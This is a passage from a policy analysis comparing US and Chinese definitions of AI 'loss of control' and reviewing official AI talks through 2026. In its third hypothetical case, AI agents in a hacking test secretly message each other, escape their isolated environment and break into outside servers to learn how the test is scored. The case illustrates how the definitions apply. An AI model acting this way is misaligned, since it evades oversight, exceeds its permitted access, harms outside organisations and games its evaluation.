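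He then listed two types. The first is behavioural, in which an AI agent leaves its predefined course and causes unpredictable physical consequences. The second, also from Framework 2.0, concerns knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Models absorb some of this knowledge in training, and terrorists could use the models to design or make such weapons. The English edition misstates the condition for this danger as "without insufficient management", while the Chinese edition refers to a failure to manage the knowledge effectively.

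The weapons example fits awkwardly under Li's definition because it involves losing control of knowledge, not necessarily of the AI system. American usage has been just as loose. Stix and colleagues found that US defense documents have used "loss of control" for adversaries gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, and for lost, stolen or compromised information. The Chinese team may be starting to separate misuse from loss of control. In March 2026, CISS published a report devoted to the misuse of AI by non-state actors, with a chapter by Li on domestic ways to reduce the risk.

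Li also suggested applying two tests from international law to AI systems by analogy. Courts have used these tests to decide whether a state is responsible for what an armed group does, and Li proposed putting an AI system in the group's place. A state has "overall control" of a group if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions, in addition to financing, training, equipping or supporting it. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the actions in question.

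The analogy has difficulties. People use AI agents to avoid having to order every step, so an agent that was working perfectly would often fail the test of effective control. The test of overall control is too easy to pass. A company that built an agent, equipped it and planned its work might pass while having no means of stopping it. Li's definition also describes oversight and intervention as "effective", but seems to use the word in its everyday sense. A reader who gave it the legal meaning would often count agents that were working properly as out of control.

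### Three cases

Neither published entry contains worked cases. The verdicts that follow are inferences from the wording and have no endorsement from either team.

If a military drone turns off its route because of a software fault, and its operator notices within seconds and shuts it down, there was no loss of control under the American definition, since a human was overseeing the drone and could stop it. Li's English text suggests that there was, because the drone failed to operate as intended. His Chinese text is less clear. It says that the system *cannot* (不能) operate in accordance with the objectives, which suggests an incapacity more lasting than one wrong turn. Stix and colleagues would call such an event at most a "deviation", their term for harm that is limited and relatively easy to contain.

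If the two governments agreed to notify each other of every loss of control, Chinese officials using the English text might report dozens of faults while American officials reported none. Each side would be following its own definition, but the Chinese could reasonably suspect the Americans of hiding faults.

In the second case, a terrorist asks a model for help in making a chemical weapon, and the model helps. The American definition does not seem to apply, because a human is successfully directing the system. It might apply if "humans" meant the developer. China Daily quoted a report on AI risks as warning that "open-weight models", which anyone can download, "cannot be recalled once released", and the developer of such a model has no way to direct or oversee the terrorist's copy. But if "humans" meant the developer, every downloaded model would be out of control, including those used for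 harmless tasks.

Li's general definition also leaves unclear whose objectives count, but his weapons example covers this case, so he would call it a loss of control. The example does not cover a fraudster who used the same model to write convincing emails. If the two countries jointly promised to prevent loss of control, China could therefore believe it had committed to keeping weapons knowledge away from terrorists, while the Americans believed they had promised only to keep AI systems under supervision.

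For the third case, suppose a company tests its AI agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated. Without the staff's knowledge, the agents exchange messages, get out of the environment and break into another organisation's servers to find out how the test is scored.

Li's definition covers the break-in fairly easily. The company wants to test the agents' skills and does not intend for them to attack outsiders. An objective that people intend normally includes some limits on how to pursue it, so the agents can depart from that objective even while trying to do well in the test.

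The American definition is harder to apply because of the word "unable". If the staff can end the test whenever they choose, they are able to oversee the agents but have failed to do so. On the other hand, they cannot oversee messages on a channel they do not know exists. The definition probably covers any period when the staff do not know what the agents are doing, but the company could reasonably argue that it does not. The entry on an out-of-control military crisis does not apply because these agents are not a military asset.

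The legal tests would cause another dispute. The company equipped the agents and set their task, which resembles overall control, but it did not have effective control unless someone ordered the break-in. Courts use the effective control test to decide who is responsible, so the company could use Li's analogy to argue that an attack it never ordered was not its act. The 2024 Chinese entry on controllability strongly supports the opposite conclusion, because it makes a human ultimately responsible for what an AI system does.

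## Reception, use in official talks, and limits

At the January 2025 Brookings webinar, the people who praised the glossaries had worked on them, taken part in the dialogue or funded it. They know better than outsiders whether comparing definitions helped them understand each other, but they are less reliable on whether it has helped anyone else.

Dong Ting of the Chinese team made the most careful case. She said that when the teams discussed "meaningful human control", they were also mapping how each country's technological traditions, security culture and perceptions of risk shape its view of AI. For her the point was "understanding why we define things differently". The discussions may well have done this, and the participants probably learned a good deal that they did not publish, but the published entries do not explain the differences. For example, the Chinese entry on human control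 requires confirmation before a strike and the American one does not, and neither team comments on the reason.

Her colleague Xiao Qian was more guarded. She believed the dialogue had achieved its original aims of creating a channel of communication and some mutual understanding, but said tension between the two countries had left progress "to some degree limited".

In *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, China Daily's report on the webinar, Xu (2025) attributed the phrase "shared glossary" to Colin Kahl, but Kahl does not use it in Brookings' transcript. Xu quoted only people who had spoken at the event, so the article is not an outside assessment either.

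In October 2026, Brookings, one of the glossaries' two publishers, hosted a discussion in which outside experts considered what official US–China talks on AI should do first. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the speakers recommended technical exchanges, safety testing and communication about incidents. The article does not mention the glossaries, but a short news report leaves out a lot, so this is only weak evidence that the speakers did not consider them useful.

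### Human control of nuclear weapons

Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funds the dialogue, claimed at the webinar that progress on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary".

The two teams' shared understanding on nuclear weapons predates the glossaries. In April 2024 Brookings reported that they already agreed that humans, not AI, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. Brookings also reported in that passage that the teams had identified the need for a glossary. The glossaries came out on 30 August, and presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle of human control in Lima, Peru, that November.

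Publication came before the presidents' endorsement and could have influenced it, but nobody at the webinar offered evidence that it had. The United States needed no persuading, because it had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. The change in 2024 was that China joined the United States in a statement of this kind, and neither Forrest nor Kahl explained why.

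Forrest may have been thinking of the drafting rather than the publication. The terminology group began work in August 2023, so its discussions could have helped the teams reach their understanding. The rest of the dialogue is at least as likely a source. Kahl said the agreement had come to light "during our track two discussions". Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed the war games, recalled that even her first scenarios included AI and nuclear use. She never told the players which country had caused the accident, and in later games Chinese and American experts played on the same team. These discussions and games could plausibly have led the experts to a common view, but they do not show that the experts changed their presidents' minds.

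Human control of a nuclear launch also requires little agreement on terminology. Both governments already reserve the decision for their leaders, and the phrase "decision to use nuclear weapons" is fairly clear. The harder cases come earlier, when an AI system warns of an incoming attack or recommends a response. A leader with minutes to act on such a warning still makes the decision but may have little to go on except the system's output, a problem the Lima statement does not address.

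### Official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint text. Under President Donald Trump, trade negotiators later took up AI. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up a trade council, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI within their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

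Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the visit, reported that the next round would be in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

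Describing the American plans on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The glossaries had a very similar aim.

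It is unclear whether the November round took place. The governments had announced no separate date for it by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, the caption to a commentary by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still gave November as the planned date. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a meeting that Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, and the governments may count that as the round. No report of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December.

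Official statements from these meetings also do not appear to cite the glossaries or use their definitions. The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting would have been clearer with such definitions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Bessent as saying the leaders agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

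A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. The two teams' entries on human control also differ over whether an officer who launches a weapon and then only watches it has exercised enough control. Bessent did not explain which military actions are "major", so each government can decide for itself. According to BigGo Finance, Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition".

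### The dispute over "super intelligence"

The two governments use different names for the technology. Trump renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, at the UN General Assembly in September, shortly before Xi's visit. The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026) quotes his post saying he would discuss SI with Xi but wanted "to leave it exactly where it is".

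After the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while China announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Beijing did not confirm this. Asked about the American wording, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China attached importance to the US position and respected "their choice of the term", according to People's Daily Online's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). By saying "their", the spokesperson described the term as an American choice, not a joint one. The spokesperson added that the parties could seek consensus as the technology developed. Two months later in Shenzhen,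 Xi still spoke of AI, while Trump spoke of super intelligence.

The difference is harmless as long as both governments treat the words as synonyms, and Bessent mostly seems to. But superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. According to EconoTimes, the White House said the term was for the "emerging technologies" covered by the arrangement, which could mean something narrower than all AI. If a fairly simple system that directs ships in a Chinese port failed and caused a collision with an American vessel, it would plainly be an AI incident, but an American official who took the name of the dialogue literally could deny that the new channel covered it. Similarly, a promise that SI will not act autonomously in major military operations might not apply to a drone running a basic image-recognition program.

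Beijing's answer avoided a public quarrel, at the price of leaving the scope of the talks vague.

### Whether definitions are the obstacle

A simpler explanation for slow progress than vocabulary is that the two governments want different things, distrust each other and have few ways to check each other's promises. No glossary could settle these disagreements. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi called for safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal could test the détente. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

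Members of the Chinese team have said much the same, including Sun Chenghao in his June 2026 essay. Xiao said at the Brookings webinar that declining trust and technological competition had made it less certain that the two countries could establish confidence-building measures. New sanctions made even the unofficial talks harder.

Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, compared AI with cyberspace. He said governments had spent a lot of time on norms for responsible states in cyberspace, but without the technology to verify behaviour, they ended up accusing each other of breaking the norms. This happened even though a UN expert group that included China and the United States had agreed on eleven norms in 2015. Lu concluded that diplomats should pay more attention to technical matters. He thought AI safety was a good place to start because neither country wants AI to get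 out of control.

Dong raised a different problem in her September 2025 commentary, which treated defining risk as a form of competition. A country gains influence if others accept its account of which dangers matter and who should manage them. On that view, a government may reject a definition it fully understands, and comparing glossaries will not change its position.

Verification does depend on definitions, however. Inspectors cannot check a ban on autonomous weapons until governments decide which weapons it covers, and some definitions are much easier to check than others. Inspectors could count the drones at an airfield, but it would be far harder to establish that a drone always waits for human approval before it strikes, because this may depend on a software setting that its operators can change in seconds. Careful drafting can make an agreement easier to verify, but governments would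 still have to agree to let inspectors in.

Definitions matter most for the incident channel, which needs no inspectors but does need a rule for when one government should warn another about an accident. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, made this argument in October 2026 in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Citing people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, it wrote that the November talks could start with what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control. It argued that later coordination would be impossible if the two sides could not agree on "major risk". It also called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one.

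Christopher LaRoche raised a related worry in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. As EconoTimes summarised it, one of the two countries could mistake a technical failure for an attack because they have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

Negotiators can see from the two entries on "loss of control" that they have to settle whether a system that departs from its intended goals is out of control while people can still stop it. But neither entry grades incidents by severity, so an official couldn't use them to decide which incidents are serious enough to report.

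There is some reason to think such ideas pass from the unofficial talks to the official ones. Yuyuan Tantian spoke to core participants in a US–China Track II dialogue, but did not identify the dialogue or mention a glossary.

At the October event, China Daily reported, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating detailed disclosure requirements. They could begin without agreed definitions, and officials could then work out a threshold for disclosure from real cases. This seems more practical than settling the definitions first, since the governments disagree about what to call the technology. But until they had a threshold, each side could stay silent about an embarrassing incident without breaking any rule.

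James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the same event that arms control was the wrong framework for now. He cited different perceptions of risk and a lack of data, and thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. Such documents can use looser definitions than a treaty, so parallel glossaries might be more useful for them.

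### The nuclear powers' glossary

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the glossary of nuclear terms that Xiao cited as a precedent. She said it had taken ten years of difficult discussions, although the five countries had published a first edition in 2015. Unlike the CISS and Brookings experts, its authors represented their governments and agreed on a single text, so it is a better test of what shared definitions can achieve.

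In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan, even though the two governments had an agreed nuclear vocabulary. The episode fits the view that interests matter more than shared terms. It would be unfair to expect a glossary to outweigh a dispute over Taiwan, though, and the shared terms may have made other exchanges clearer.

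Ten years would also be too long for AI because its terms can change quickly. Trump, for example, renamed the technology in a single speech. An official text might also need to involve countries other than the US and China. Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance, so terms agreed only with the US would not be enough for China.

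### Missing terms

The teams' reliance on government publications also limited which terms they could define well. Schneider pointed out at the Brookings webinar that the United States had publicly set out its policies on military AI, while participants in the dialogue were still waiting for comparable statements from China. The Chinese team therefore had less official policy to draw on. The American glossary has no entry for "super intelligence", which became the administration's preferred term in 2026.

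Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no entry of its own on either team's 2024 list or among the American risk terms, even though the teams disagreed about it. Schneider described it as AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities. She said the "alphabet soup" of terms for AI's development showed why the glossary was so important. Ryan Hass, who moderated the webinar, had the impression that the Chinese participants were more sceptical about when, or whether, AGI would arrive.

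Dong attributed the gap partly to philosophy. In her account, Chinese thinkers tend to see intelligence as something that accumulates through experience and setbacks and is never complete, while a Western tradition that sees knowledge as transcending experience makes AGI seem achievable. She also said that Chinese start-ups focus on applications because they have to earn money quickly, whereas American investors can afford to wait. She denied that Chinese researchers doubted AI's potential, though many were not convinced that large language models were the only path to AGI.

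Her colleagues did not all agree. Lu believed the current technological path would not lead to AGI, while Xiao said that some Chinese scientists strongly expected AGI and that the debate in China was fierce. If Chinese experts are this divided, national philosophy probably explains less than Dong suggested. AI has become far more capable since January 2025, so the missing entry matters more now.

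Schneider thought the practical question was whether leaders believe they have AGI and are therefore willing to delegate large strategic decisions to it. Parallel entries for AGI could have been useful here, because if one government called a system AGI much sooner than the other, it might also hand over decisions sooner, and its rival would want to know that before a crisis.

The glossaries also lack an entry on the difference between safety and security. English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for preventing harm that an AI system causes through accidents or unintended aims, and "security" for protecting it against people who attack, steal or abuse it. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. In Xinhua's report on the Shenzhen meeting, Xi calls for coordination against the "security risks" of AI, which an American reader might take to mean hacking. If the original word was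 *anquan*, "safety risks" would have been an equally good translation.

*Anquan* can mean both safety and security, which could affect the incident channel. If the Chinese text of an agreement required each side to report *anquan* incidents, Chinese officials could expect to hear about the theft of a model as well as a malfunction. American officials whose text said "safety incidents" might report only the malfunction. Chinese nuclear specialists avoid the problem by using *he anquan* (核安全) for nuclear safety and *he anbao* (核安保) for nuclear security. AI negotiators could adopt a similar pair of terms or list the kinds of incident they want reported.
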